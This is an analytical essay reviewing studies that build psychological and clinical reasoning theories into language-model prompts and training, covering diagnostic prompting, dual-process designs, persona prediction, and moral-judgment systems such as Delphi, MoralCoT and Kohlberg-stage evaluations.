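Medical students learn several ways to reach a diagnosis, and a developer can write any of them into a prompt. Medicine is a good field for testing whether this helps, because a diagnosis is right or wrong however it was reached. Savage, Nayak and colleagues (2024) ran an early test with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability*. They expected prompts modelled on doctors' reasoning to outperform an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt.

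### Five prompts for the same patient

Each prompt combined an instruction with two worked examples. In one example, an 80-year-old woman becomes breathless and confused soon after a hip operation and has petechiae, tiny spots of bleeding under the skin. She has a fat embolism, in which fat from the bone marrow blocks blood vessels. The diagnosis is the same in all five prompts, but the reasoning that leads to it differs.

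The researchers tested the prompts on 518 questions adapted from practice material for the US medical licensing exam. They kept only questions that asked for a diagnosis and removed the multiple-choice options.

| Style | Worked reasoning for the patient | GPT-3.5 correct | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | Notes the main findings and names the disease | 46% | 76% |
| Intuitive | Matches the findings to a disease they usually go with | 48% | 77% |
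| Analytic | Explains how blocked vessels would cause each symptom | 40% | 78% |
| Differential diagnosis | Lists six possible causes, then uses the petechiae to choose | 38% | 78% |
| Bayesian | Starts with a probability of 0.05% and raises it with each finding | 42% | 72% |

The ordinary prompt is a fairly good control for the clinical styles, since it also has two worked examples and asks for steps. GPT-3.5 scored 31% with neither examples nor step-by-step reasoning, and 15 points higher with the ordinary prompt. The best clinical style added 2 more points, which could easily be chance, while the analytic and differential styles did significantly worse than the ordinary prompt. None of GPT-4's differences from the ordinary prompt was statistically significant.

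GPT-4 also attempted 300 much harder cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It got 38% right with the ordinary prompt and 34% with the differential diagnosis prompt, again a difference that could be due to chance.

The Bayesian result says little about Bayesian reasoning, because the worked examples were poor. Under Bayes's rule, a finding changes the odds of a disease as follows:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

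The likelihood ratio is how much more common a finding is in people with the disease than in people without it. In the example, the petechiae raise the probability from 0.05% to 5%, which requires a ratio of about 105. Confusion then raises it to 10% (a ratio of about 2), and surgery raises it to 60% (a ratio of 13.5). The example gives none of these ratios, so it shows the percentages going up but not how to calculate them. The other Bayesian example gives a final probability for a heart attack but then diagnoses a different condition.

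### Why GPT-4 gained nothing

Savage and colleagues suggest three possible reasons. GPT-4's reasoning may differ so much from a doctor's that doctors' strategies don't help it. It may reach a diagnosis in some other way and then write it up in the requested style. Or it may already have been using the information in the questions as well as anyone could.

The last of these is the easiest to check, because it implies that no other system could do much better. That seems wrong for the journal cases. *Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (Patel, 2026) puts modern models' accuracy on complex cases at 60–70%, far above GPT-4's 38%. The claim could still be true of the exam questions, where GPT-4's accuracy was already close to 80%.

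To test whether a model's reasoning leads to its diagnosis or only justifies one it has already picked, researchers could edit the reasoning before the model answers, for example by deleting the correct disease from the list of possibilities. If the model still named that disease, the list probably didn't lead to the diagnosis. Savage and colleagues instead checked 100 of GPT-4's explanations for false logic, and found it in 65% of those with wrong answers and 18% of those with right ones. A doctor could treat false logic as a warning sign, but it doesn't show that the reasoning led to the answer, because a model that had picked a wrong answer first would also need bad logic to defend it.

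Testing whether GPT-4 reasons differently from doctors would require measurements inside the network. Having doctors answer the same questions in each reasoning style would also help. Savage and colleagues assume that these styles make people more accurate, but no doctors took part in their comparison.

Another, simpler possibility is that GPT-4 already considers alternative diagnoses whenever someone asks it to think step by step. Researchers could check this by counting how often its ordinary answers compare several diseases.

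### Structured prompts with newer models

Many newer systems are reasoning models, which developers have trained to work through a problem at length before answering, so prompting them to do this helps less. In *Enhancing privacy-preserving deployable large language models for perioperative complication detection*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had models search hospital records for 22 surgical complications. Asking for reasoning before each conclusion significantly improved the general models' performance, but the gains for reasoning models were small and not significant.

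Splitting the task differently helped small models much more. The researchers asked about one complication at a time instead of all 22 at once. On records from a second hospital, this raised a four-billion-parameter model's F1 score, which penalises both missed complications and false alarms, from 0.28 to 0.54. Fine-tuning raised it to 0.64, compared with 0.69 for human experts. This method makes the task easier without depending on a theory of how doctors think.

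Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, reused the same 300 journal cases to test eight current models. Each model wrote opinions in the roles of several specialists and combined them into a report, either freely or in a structured clinical format. A model judge calibrated against doctors' ratings scored the reports on 190 of the cases. Seven of the eight models scored higher with the structured format, but the choice of model affected scores more than the format did.

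The structured format helped most with the patient management plan, where the average score rose from 2.44 to 2.74. The 2024 results measured only whether the diagnosis was right, so the two findings are compatible. A format can lead a model to include what a good report needs without making it better at identifying the disease.

Other studies have found larger benefits. In *Ethical implications of using general-purpose LLMs in clinical settings*, prompts that asked models to reflect on their own thinking or put safety first gave the highest diagnostic accuracy, with a mean difference of 8.4 points. The models included o3, a reasoning model. *Dissecting Clinical Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) found that prompts with reasoning steps raised F1 by up to 14 points over the best prompts without examples. Structured prompts can still help, but these gains don't show that a doctor's way of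 thinking is the best structure.

Expert doctors are thought to rely on schemas, reusable patterns that link a type of case to the findings that matter. If models also use schemas, their explanations of two kidney cases should be more alike than their explanations of a kidney case and a lung case. To test this, Patel collected 750 explanations from five models and turned each into a diagram of findings, diagnoses and the links between them.

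One of the prompts told the models to summarise the problem, test each diagnosis and then defend or change it. With this prompt, the models wrote roughly a third more analysis of what distinguishes one disease from another. This made the text look more like a doctor's, but it did not make it more consistent across similar cases. The average similarity score was 0.460 for both related and unrelated cases.

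This is what one would expect if the models were writing up their answers in the requested style, but the evidence is weak because the measure is noisy. When two different models diagrammed the same explanation, their diagrams had a similarity of only 0.593. Patel also had no doctors' explanations for comparison.

### Fast and slow thinking

The contrast between intuitive and analytic reasoning is also the basis of dual-process theory. System 1 is fast, automatic and effortless, like recognising a face, while System 2 is slow and deliberate, like doing long division. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) traces the modern theory to work in the 1970s by the psychologists Peter Wason and Jonathan Evans. Keith Stanovich and Richard West later introduced the names System 1 and System 2, and Daniel Kahneman made them famous in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*.

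Wason and Evans studied a puzzle in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. Suppose the rule is that a card with an A on one side has a 4 on the other, and the visible sides are A, D, 4 and 7. The right choices are A and 7, but many people choose A and 4, the symbols named in the rule. When asked why, they give logical-sounding reasons that don't seem to have driven the choice. People, too, can explain an answer with reasoning they didn't use to reach it, so a doctor's account of their reasoning may not reliably show how they solved a case.

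Critics doubt that there are two systems. Magda Osman argued that the evidence fits a single system whose properties vary by degree. Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul pointed out that the supposed features of each system don't always occur together. For example, a process can be fast but deliberate. Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer argued that intuitive and deliberate judgments both follow rules, which differ in how complex and accessible they are.

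The theory is even harder to apply to language models. Roitman calls them System 2 machines because they produce text one token at a time and can reason in steps. In *Exploring System 1 and 2 communication for latent reasoning in LLMs*, Coda-Forno, Zhao and colleagues (2025) note that people often liken these models to System 1 because they are fast and fluent. If the same network can have either label, the label doesn't help a developer much in deciding what to build. Roitman treats the terms as an analogy and doesn't claim that networks work like human minds.

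### Two networks against one

Coda-Forno and colleagues tested a design that takes the analogy literally, using separate networks for fluent writing and slow thought. The first, the "Base", reads the text and writes the answer. The second, the "Coprocessor", reads the Base's internal record of the text and sends back a short series of vectors, or lists of numbers. The Base uses these like extra tokens, so they can in principle carry reasoning that never appears in words. Luyang Liu and others trained only the Coprocessor in an earlier version of this design. Coda-Forno and colleagues got better results by training both networks together.

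The control was a single network trained on the same data, with the same number of extra tokens but about half as many weights. The researchers built both systems from two small models, GPT-2 and a version of Qwen-3.

| Test | Single network, no extra tokens | Single network, extra tokens | Two networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, average of five general benchmarks | 47.5% | 48.1% | 48.5% |
| Qwen-3, average of five general benchmarks | 40.7% | 40.7% | 49.4% |
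| GPT-2, mathematics word problems | not reported | 26.5% | 31.5% |
| Qwen-3, mathematics word problems | not reported | 38.5% | 38.6% |

On the general benchmarks, the two-network system gained only one point with GPT-2, and the single network with extra tokens achieved a little over half of that gain. With Qwen-3, the two-network system gained 8.7 points, and the single network achieved none of that gain.

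For the mathematics problems, the best available baseline is the earlier two-network design, which scored 16.5% with GPT-2 and 22.4% with Qwen-3. The single network matched 10 of the 15 points gained with GPT-2 and nearly all of the 16 gained with Qwen-3.

Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that current two-network designs mostly add computation. The mathematics results largely support this, especially for Qwen-3, but Qwen-3's results on general benchmarks don't. The extra training had lowered Qwen-3's scores on those benchmarks, so the second network may have limited the damage rather than improved reasoning. The researchers also trained a single GPT-2 with as many weights as the two networks combined, and it predicted text better than the two-network system. They acknowledge that this comparison disadvantaged the two-network system because half of it had to learn from scratch.

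Separating the networks also didn't produce much division of labour. After general training, the Coprocessor's vectors were so redundant that the directions in which one varied captured about 99% of the variation in the others. When the researchers added a penalty that pushed the vectors apart, accuracy on a number puzzle (using 19, 36, 55 and 7 to make 65, for instance) rose from 51.1% to 62.6%. But the penalty also made the system worse at predicting ordinary text.

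The training schedule mattered more than the second network. On the mathematics problems, the two-network GPT-2 scored 11.2% when trained directly on the task and 31.5% when the researchers replaced written reasoning steps with vectors a few at a time. This 20-point gain was larger than the 5-point lead over the single network.

### Training towards each style

A developer can also build dual-process theory into the training examples. In *Reasoning on a Spectrum*, Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2025) created 2,000 questions, each with an intuitive (System 1) answer and a deliberate (System 2) one. One question is whether you find it hard to move on from the first travel deal you see. In the System 1 answer, the respondent admits to judging every later price against the first, while the System 2 answer is advice to compare more options.

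GPT-4o wrote most of the answers from an expert's examples, and the expert revised about 20% of them. The researchers then adjusted the answers so that both kinds averaged 82 to 84 tokens. They trained some models to prefer the intuitive answers and others to prefer the deliberate ones. These are some of the results for Llama 3 8B with one of the two training methods:

| Benchmark | Original model | Trained towards System 1 | Trained towards System 2 |
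|---|---|---|---|
| AddSub (simple arithmetic) | 82.5% | 80.8% | 89.9% |
| SingleEq (one-equation problems) | 90.7% | 77.2% | 94.4% |
| GSM8K (longer word problems) | 78.5% | 77.0% | 79.4% |
| CSQA (common sense) | 71.4% | 72.8% | 71.4% |
| StrategyQA (common sense) | 67.6% | 68.2% | 60.9% |

Training towards System 2 improved arithmetic, mostly on the easier problems, but greatly lowered one of the common-sense scores, StrategyQA. Training towards System 1 made arithmetic worse and raised the common-sense scores by less than 1.5 points. The StrategyQA drop nearly disappeared with the other training method, under which the System 2 model scored 67.4%, so deliberate thinking doesn't necessarily cause it.

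Surprisingly, training on answers about travel deals and diets affected arithmetic. The benchmarks are also theory-neutral. Prompting the original Llama to think step by step hardly changed its scores, so the training added something that an ordinary instruction did not.

But the experiment can't show that dual-process theory was responsible for the results. Many of the System 1 answers are examples of bad reasoning, such as one that says a diet obviously works because celebrities follow it. Training a model to prefer or reject such answers could change how careful it is without creating two modes of thought. The System 2 models also wrote more when producing their final answers, even though the training answers were equally long, and the extra text may have helped with arithmetic. A matched control could use careful and careless answers unrelated to Kahneman's list of biases.

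Ziabari and colleagues also trained seven models on mixtures of the two kinds of answer. As the share of System 2 answers rose, arithmetic scores rose steadily and common-sense scores fell. That looks more like a continuum than two separate systems, but changing the mixture gradually would probably produce gradual changes in any case.

### When the task is to predict people

Theory did better in the PB&J (Psychology of Behavior and Judgments) project. In *Improving Language Model Personas via Rationalization with Psychological Scaffolds*, Joshi, Ren and colleagues (2025) had models predict how particular people would answer opinion surveys or rate films. The model received a person's demographic details and eight of their earlier answers or ratings. It explained why the person might have given each one, then used these explanations to predict new answers or ratings.

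Some explanations were free-form, while others had to use a theory. The Big Five describes personality by traits such as extraversion and conscientiousness. Shalom Schwartz's theory describes what people value, such as security or independence. The theory of primal world beliefs describes how people see the world, for example as safe or enticing. If someone was dissatisfied with their job, a Big Five explanation might be that they were extraverted and the job offered too little company.

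The table shows how often GPT-4's predictions were correct.

| Information in the prompt | Opinions | Film ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics only | 45.7% | 35.3% |
| Demographics and earlier judgments | 49.6% | 34.8% |
| The same, with ordinary chain of thought | 49.2% | 30.2% |
| The same, with free-form explanations | 53.7% | 24.8% |
| The same, with Big Five explanations | 53.6% | 35.8% |
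| The same, with explanations from Schwartz's values | 53.5% | 39.9% |
| The same, with explanations from primal world beliefs | 54.4% | 38.0% |

All three theories beat ordinary chain of thought on both tasks. But chain of thought reasons about the new question, whereas PB&J explains the person's earlier judgments, so the two methods differ in more than the use of a theory. The free-form explanations are a better control because they also explain the earlier judgments. On opinions, they did about as well as the theories. With Mistral 7B, a smaller model, they did slightly better than all three.

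On film ratings, explanations based on Schwartz's values scored 4.6 points higher than the best result without explanations, and those based on primal world beliefs scored 2.7 points higher. The Big Five gained only 0.5 points, which wasn't statistically significant, so the benefit came from theories of values and beliefs rather than personality traits. Schwartz's values beat free-form explanations by 15 points, but that gap exaggerates the benefit because free-form explanations did much worse than no explanations.

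Length doesn't seem to explain the results. In a smaller study, 100 people explained their own survey answers. GPT-4 predicted their other answers correctly 48.5% of the time using these explanations, compared with 46.7% using primal world beliefs, although the explanations were only a third as long. Across the kinds of explanation the models wrote, length had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.03).

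Schwartz's theory may help here because it describes what people's answers depend on, and the model has to predict those answers. A theory of differential diagnosis instead describes how a doctor reaches an answer, which a model may reach another way. If someone values independence, that could affect their ratings of many different films, so a model that infers the value from eight ratings can use it to predict a ninth. A free-form explanation might be only that the person enjoyed a particular courtroom scene, which is little help in predicting their rating of a science-fiction film. Explanations based on values can help with prediction even if they aren't the person's real reasons, and Joshi and colleagues caution that they may not be.

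A theory about the right subject isn't always enough. The analytic prompt for diagnosis was about how disease works, and it didn't significantly help GPT-4, perhaps because GPT-4 already used that knowledge. The same may be true of opinion surveys, where free-form explanations worked well. Everyday explanations of why people hold their opinions are common in the text that models learn from.

The same reasoning makes a stronger case for using appraisal theory in a supportive chatbot, because the theory describes the user rather than the network. To test this reasoning on film ratings, researchers could have the model explain each rating in terms of genre, director and pace, with no psychology. They could also give it explanations written for a different person, much as the test of Bridge used random decisions. If Schwartz's values still produced better results, the improvement would be due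 to the theory itself.

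## Theories of moral judgment in systems that rate right and wrong

Psychologists also have theories of how people decide that an act is wrong, and several groups of researchers have built them into language models. Delphi, the best-known system for rating right and wrong, used none of these theories. This model from the Allen Institute for AI, introduced in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021), reads a short description of an act and returns a verdict such as "it's good" or "it's rude".

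Delphi is a network with 11 billion parameters that was trained on common-sense questions, then fine-tuned on 1.7 million example judgments of everyday situations, most of them made by paid online workers. It handled small changes of context well. For example, it judged that killing a bear was wrong, that killing a bear to save a child was okay, and that killing a bear to please a child was wrong.

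In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, the journal version, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) give two reasons for having models learn from examples instead of principles. The first is that models have trouble applying abstract rules when the rules conflict, as when someone lies to protect a loved one's feelings. The second is that a large collection of other people's judgments leaves less room for the researchers' own values. They trace the idea to John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that philosophers could collect people's judgments of many cases and look for patterns that reveal their underlying values.

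Delphi agreed with the workers on 92.8% of examples it hadn't seen, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3 and 79.5% for GPT-4. But the test examples came from the same collection as Delphi's training examples, so Delphi had learned how these workers tend to answer and the other models had not. GPT-3's agreement rose to 82.8% when its prompt included some examples. Delphi reached 86.9% after training on 0.1% of the data, fewer than 2,000 judgments. Much of Delphi's lead therefore probably came from knowing the test's conventions.

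### What went wrong with Delphi

The researchers put Delphi on a public website. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that people easily got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts from it, and that the site added a disclaimer within days. Delphi also gave a favorable verdict on spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us* reports that it rated becoming a robot "bad" but becoming a cyborg "acceptable". According to Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*, the researchers noted that Delphi struggled to judge unlawful acts, such as running a red light when in a hurry.

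Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) argued in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* that fixing individual answers would not address the main problem, because such a model is "unsafe at any accuracy". Some of their objections concern the data. Delphi calls it "bad" to drink soy milk if you are allergic to soy, which is a health problem rather than a moral failing. A one-line description also leaves out context that could change the verdict.

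Talat and colleagues' deeper objections would apply even with perfect data. They argued that people work out ethics through debate and dissent, which an average of opinions at one moment can't replace. Jiang and colleagues had presented Delphi as descriptive, meaning that it reports what people think, but Talat and colleagues replied that telling someone an act is wrong is a prescription, whatever the developers intend. They also objected that nobody can hold the model responsible for that prescription.

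In the journal version, Jiang and colleagues describe Delphi as predicting the judgments of US participants, most of them educated and white, and acknowledge pervasive biases and limited cultural awareness. They say they don't necessarily endorse the judgments in their data. They now argue that a moral system needs principles imposed from above as well as examples, and they include two experiments that combine them. But they still call the data a "textbook" and conclude that AI systems need explicit moral teaching. A textbook is supposed to be right, so these concessions don't fully answer the objection.

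### Asking what a rule is for

*When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) wrote a theory of moral judgment into a language model's prompt. The theory, contractualism, bases moral decisions on what the people affected would agree to. In its psychological version, people deciding whether to make an exception to a rule consider what the rule is for, whether the exception would defeat that purpose, and what else is at stake.

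The researchers tested this on 148 short cases about three rules: no cutting in line, no interfering with someone else's property, and no "cannonballing" into the pool at a summer camp. American participants had said whether breaking the rule was acceptable in each case, and the most common answer counted as correct. For example, 88% of participants would let a diabetic customer who urgently needs sugar order at a deli without waiting, but only 5% would let a traveller whose flight leaves in three hours skip an airport queue.

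The method, MoralCoT, asks the model a series of questions and adds each answer to the prompt before asking the next. For the diabetic customer, good answers might run as follows:

1. **What is the rule for, and does this act defeat its purpose?** Queues serve people in a fair and orderly way, and a rare medical exception doesn't undermine that.
2. **Who would be worse off, and by how much?** The other customers would wait slightly longer.
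3. **Who would be better off, and by how much?** The diabetic customer would avoid a medical emergency.
4. **Taking all this into account, is it OK to break the rule?** Yes.

The model was InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that follows instructions. Delphi++ is a version of Delphi with extra training data. The main measure is F1, averaged here over the allowed and forbidden cases so that a system can't score well by always giving the same answer.

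| System | F1, all cases | Accuracy, all cases | F1, queues | F1, property | F1, pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no" | 46.0 | 60.8% | 33.3 | 70.6 | 33.3 |
| Delphi++ | 58.3 | 62.2% | 36.6 | 70.6 | 40.8 |
| InstructGPT, plain question | 53.9 | 64.4% | 42.4 | 70.0 | 50.5 |
| InstructGPT, MoralCoT | 64.5 | 66.1% | 62.1 | 70.7 | 54.0 |

MoralCoT raised F1 by more than 10 points but accuracy by less than two. With the plain question, InstructGPT forbade almost everything, and nearly all its errors (98.5%) were exceptions it should have allowed. With MoralCoT that share fell to 67%, because the model allowed more exceptions, some rightly and some wrongly. MoralCoT did not bring the model closer to the proportion of people who would allow each exception. The average gap was 0.38 with either prompt, larger than the 0.26 that would have come from always answering "no".

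Most of the improvement came from the queue cases. Performance on the property cases barely improved. The researchers had invented the pool rule so that no model could have seen it, and the gain on that rule was smaller than the variation between differently worded prompts.

The model also did worse than random guessing on the step most distinctive of the theory. When Jin and colleagues checked its answers about whether an act defeats a rule's purpose, its F1 was 36.6, compared with 41.5 for random guessing. It did better on who would lose (55.0) and who would benefit (44.2). So the improvement may have come from weighing harms and benefits, which is part of many other theories, or just from reasoning for longer before answering no.

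The main results don't include a generic prompt to think step by step, which would help to separate these possibilities. The researchers also built the test around contractualism, varying the features it treats as important, such as who benefits and by how much. Other questions might work better for other kinds of moral problem. InstructGPT is also long superseded, and many current models reason at length without being asked, so the size of the gain is a poor guide to how much they would improve.

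### Labels from Moral Foundations Theory

Contractualism gives a model questions to work through. Moral Foundations Theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and others developed from 2004 onwards, instead lists what people's moral judgments are about:

- **Care:** protecting others from suffering.
- **Fairness:** treating people justly and not cheating.
- **Loyalty:** standing by one's group.
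- **Authority:** respecting roles, traditions and order.
- **Sanctity:** keeping people and things pure or holy.
- **Liberty:** leaving people free to make their own decisions, which some versions of the theory omit.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied what models learn from these labels in *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*. They first trained BERT, a small older language model, to name the foundation behind a situation or a rule of thumb. With rules of thumb, it soon got almost every training example right but did much worse on new ones. They then reduced the task to two categories and increased the training set to as many as 210,000 examples, but accuracy on new examples improved only slightly on one dataset and not at all on the other. But on a standard test of whether a sentence is positive or negative, accuracy rose close to 100% with more data.

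They next fine-tuned two larger models to judge situations. Some versions gave only a judgment, while others first named the moral foundation or wrote a rule of thumb, such as "If you crash into someone's car, you should pay for their repairs." The SocialChem dataset contains everyday situations, and the MIC dataset contains chatbot replies. The scores measure how much the wording of the model's judgment overlaps with a person's, from 0 to 1.

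| Written before the judgment | Mistral, SocialChem | Mistral, MIC | Llama 3, SocialChem | Llama 3, MIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.230 | 0.071 | 0.440 | 0.109 |
| Foundation | 0.464 | 0.314 | 0.411 | 0.254 |
| Rule of thumb | 0.464 | 0.061 | 0.400 | 0.061 |
| Both | 0.463 | 0.306 | 0.370 | 0.314 |

The rule of thumb is a useful comparison because it adds moral content without using the theory's categories. On MIC, the foundation helped both models and the rule of thumb helped neither, which is good evidence that the foundation labels are useful there. On SocialChem, the rule of thumb helped Mistral as much as the foundation did, and Llama 3 did best with neither. Whether the theory helps depends on the model and the dataset.

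Liu, Jiang and colleagues explain the poor generalisation by what they call the pragmatic dilemma. Language models learn meaning largely from which words occur together, but the moral meaning of a situation depends on unstated norms and context. Kicking a child out of his own birthday party and hiding marijuana use from one's mother both fall under authority in their data, yet the descriptions have little wording in common. A model that relies on similar wording will struggle to connect them.

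To test this, the researchers looked for the training examples that most supported each new judgment, which were usually ones the network represented in a similar way. Adding foundations made Mistral rely less on close matches in wording, but mostly didn't lead it to draw on more examples with the same foundation. They conclude that Mistral had become better at using the wording but still hadn't learned the underlying moral category.

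The first part of that conclusion is better supported than the second. Models do very well on the test of positive and negative sentences, yet only about half the supporting examples had the right label, so a model can evidently generalise well without sharing a label with its supporting examples. Near-perfect accuracy in training also does not show that the moral task was easy, since a network can memorise labels that follow no consistent pattern. The annotators may have disagreed about which foundation applied.

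### A longer chain of moral steps

The same lead researcher then tried to overcome the dilemma by training models on fuller explanations. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Inference for Improving Social Reasoning Generalization in Large Language Models*, used only the 26% of MIC examples on which annotators fully agreed. They asked a DeepSeek model to explain each one in steps:

1. Identify the actions mentioned in a chatbot's reply.
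2. Predict their consequences.
3. Explain which moral foundations the actions uphold or violate.
4. Say whether the reply is positive or negative about those consequences.

They then fine-tuned three small models on the explanations. When these models inferred the foundations themselves, they correctly classified 69% to 77% of replies as acceptable, unacceptable or neutral, compared with 63% to 67% for models trained on ordinary chain-of-thought explanations by the same DeepSeek model. This comparison is much better controlled than any in the MoralCoT results, because both groups learned from step-by-step explanations by the same teacher. But the theory-based prompts gave the teacher more guidance, since they asked more questions and defined the foundations.

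The study also includes the kind of test that the work on medical diagnosis lacked. The researchers let a model finish its reasoning, replaced the foundations it had named with the correct ones, and then asked for its judgment. Accuracy rose, so the model was using the foundations it had written down and not just adding them to a judgment it had already reached.

That is good evidence that foundations can contribute to a model's reasoning, but it doesn't show that they contribute more than the other steps would. Liu, Chen and colleagues didn't remove the steps one at a time, and only one of the four comes from Moral Foundations Theory. Testing a version that kept actions, consequences and attitude but replaced the foundations with a plain question, such as "why might someone object?", would show what the theory adds.

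### Judging first or reasoning first

Haidt proposed the social intuitionist model in 2001, arguing that people usually make moral judgments by quick intuition and find reasons afterwards, often to persuade others. James Rest's earlier four-component model describes what a person needs in order to act morally. Someone who finds a wallet, for example, must notice that keeping it would harm the owner, judge that returning it is right, put that ahead of wanting the money, and then return it.

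*Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (Kumar and Jurgens, 2025) draws on both theories to design UniMoral, a dataset that divides moral reasoning into stages. A person assesses a situation, considers possible actions, chooses one and faces the consequences. This order is closer to Rest's theory than to Haidt's, in which judgment tends to come before deliberation. But the dataset leaves out much of Rest's last two components, because choosing a survey answer requires no sacrifice or persistence.

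The dilemmas came from Reddit and from classic psychological tests, including Lawrence Kohlberg's interviews on the stages of moral development. People answered in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian or Spanish. They chose between two actions, and some rated the ethical principles and other factors behind their choice and described its consequences. They also completed questionnaires on their moral foundations and cultural values.

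Three small models then predicted these answers from one kind of information about the person at a time. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the models and languages.

| Information about the person | Which action they chose (2 options) | Main ethical principle (4 options) | Main factor (8 options) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral values | 57 | 33 | 27 |
| Cultural values | 55 | 31 | 20 |
| Their own description of themselves | 57 | 33 | 29 |
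| An earlier answer | 55 | 35 | 27 |

The models were weakest at the central stage, choosing an action, and on average did not score significantly better than chance there. They identified the ethical principle reliably better than chance only when they had seen an earlier answer. They beat chance at naming the main factor, such as emotion or responsibility, but were still usually wrong. Their accounts of the consequences resembled people's in meaning, but that similarity doesn't show whether the consequences are likely.

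In Kumar and Jurgens's results, a moral-foundations profile was about as useful as a few sentences in which people described themselves. Cultural values were less useful for finding the main factor, perhaps because the questionnaire that measures them is designed to compare societies, not individuals. Kumar and Jurgens conclude that moral values and self-descriptions greatly improve performance, but the results don't establish this. Every prompt for these three tasks included some information about the person, so there is no dilemma-only version to compare against.

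The averages also hide large differences between models. With self-descriptions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 62 to 66 on choosing the action in all six languages, while a DeepSeek reasoning model of the same size scored 45 to 53. Larger current models may well do better. The prompts told the models not to explain their answers, so UniMoral tests each stage separately and can't show whether working through the stages in order improves a model's judgment.

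*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) bears more directly on Haidt's idea. The experiment gave models 640 versions of a dilemma in which a self-driving car with failed brakes can save only one of two groups. The models appealed more to duties and rights, such as protecting the vulnerable, when they reasoned before choosing, and more to outcomes, such as the number of lives saved, when they chose first and explained afterwards.

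A model's stated reasons depend partly on when someone asks for them. This resembles Haidt's account of people, but it doesn't show that networks have intuitions. It also raises a doubt about training on explanations. In the MIC experiment, DeepSeek already had the correct judgment when it wrote its reasons, so the small models learned from justifications written after the fact. Their accuracy still improved, so such justifications can be useful in training.

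### Predicting a judgment and defending it

The moral systems all count an answer as correct when it matches what certain people said. They have no independent check like those in medicine and teaching, where a diagnosis can be wrong even if every doctor agrees with it and a tutoring method can fail even if teachers like it. A theory of how people judge should help a system match people's answers, but success doesn't show that the judgments are right.

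In one of the pool cases, a camp bans cannonballing so that splashes won't ruin the children's art, and a very small girl who makes a big splash wants to jump in. About 32% of participants would let her. The test counts "no" as correct, so a model that agrees with this minority is marked wrong, however good its reasons.

Contractualism is unusual in being both a psychological theory and a moral one. Philosophers such as Rawls and T. M. Scanlon used the idea of agreement to argue about what is right, and a developer could adopt their arguments as a standard. But Jin and colleagues tested only whether the questions predict people's answers. If careful contractualist reasoning led a model to an exception that most participants rejected, the model's score would fall.

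Moral Foundations Theory offers even less help with justification, because it lists concerns without ranking them. An employee who reports a friend's fraud is being fair to the company and disloyal to the friend, and the theory doesn't settle which matters more. Liu, Chen and colleagues treat a reply as unacceptable if it violates its underlying foundations, which turns a description of what people care about into a moral standard. By that standard, defying segregation laws was unacceptable because it violated authority.

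Sometimes a developer only needs a prediction. If a user wants to know whether a joke will offend their colleagues, the colleagues' opinions are the right thing to measure. A system could also report that most of the Americans surveyed disapproved of an act, which is a description that can be checked. Talat and colleagues' objection applies fully when the system's output is just "it's wrong", or when a user asks what they ought to do. In those cases, the developer needs reasons for thinking that the majority is right.

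Rawls later argued that people should test their principles against their judgments and be willing to revise either, a method he called reflective equilibrium. People would then have to give up a widely shared prejudice if it conflicted with a well-supported principle of justice. Jiang and colleagues accept this and had already compared Delphi's answers with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. But someone has to choose the principles and decide when they should override popular opinion, which restores much of the discretion that learning from examples was meant to reduce.

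## Training models to reason about ethics

A developer who doesn't want to train a model on majority opinion could look at how the model reasons instead of which verdict it reaches. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg studied people this way. He gave children and adults moral dilemmas and paid more attention to how they defended their choices than to what they chose. In the most famous dilemma, a man named Heinz can't afford the drug that would save his dying wife and must decide whether to steal it.

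Kohlberg sorted the answers into six stages. He thought that people go through them in order as they grow up, and that few reach the last.

| Stage | What the person appeals to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Avoiding punishment | Heinz shouldn't steal, because he would go to prison |
| 2 | Self-interest | He should steal, because he needs his wife |
| 3 | Other people's expectations | He should steal, because a good husband would |
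| 4 | Rules and laws | He shouldn't steal, because society depends on people obeying the law |
| 5 | Abstract principles behind the rules | He should steal, because property laws exist to serve people and her right to live comes first |
| 6 | Universal ethics | He should steal, because any human life matters more than property, even a stranger's |

The stage depends on the reason a person gives, so either choice can appear at any stage. Someone at stage 1 might say that Heinz should steal the drug because he would get into trouble for letting his wife die.

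### Thirteen models near the top of the scale

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) applied this scale to 13 models, from the small Ministral 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1. The models responded to the Heinz dilemma and five others, which involved a runaway trolley, an overcrowded lifeboat, a doctor deciding whether to tell a patient the truth, stolen food and a broken promise. Each dilemma came with a plain prompt, a request to reason step by step, or a request to answer as a moral philosopher. A language model then assigned a stage to each of more than 600 responses.

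| Stage | Models' responses | Typical human figures (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 5% |
| 2 | 1% | 10% |
| 3 | 3% | 15% |
| 4 | 10% | 50% |
| 5 | 55% | 15% |
| 6 | 31% | 5% |

The models gave stage 5 or 6 reasons 86% of the time, compared with about 20% for people. Model size made only a modest difference. Even Ministral 8B averaged 5.17, and no model averaged below 5. Asking for a moral philosopher's answer raised the average from 5.20 to 5.61, but the differences between prompts weren't statistically significant.

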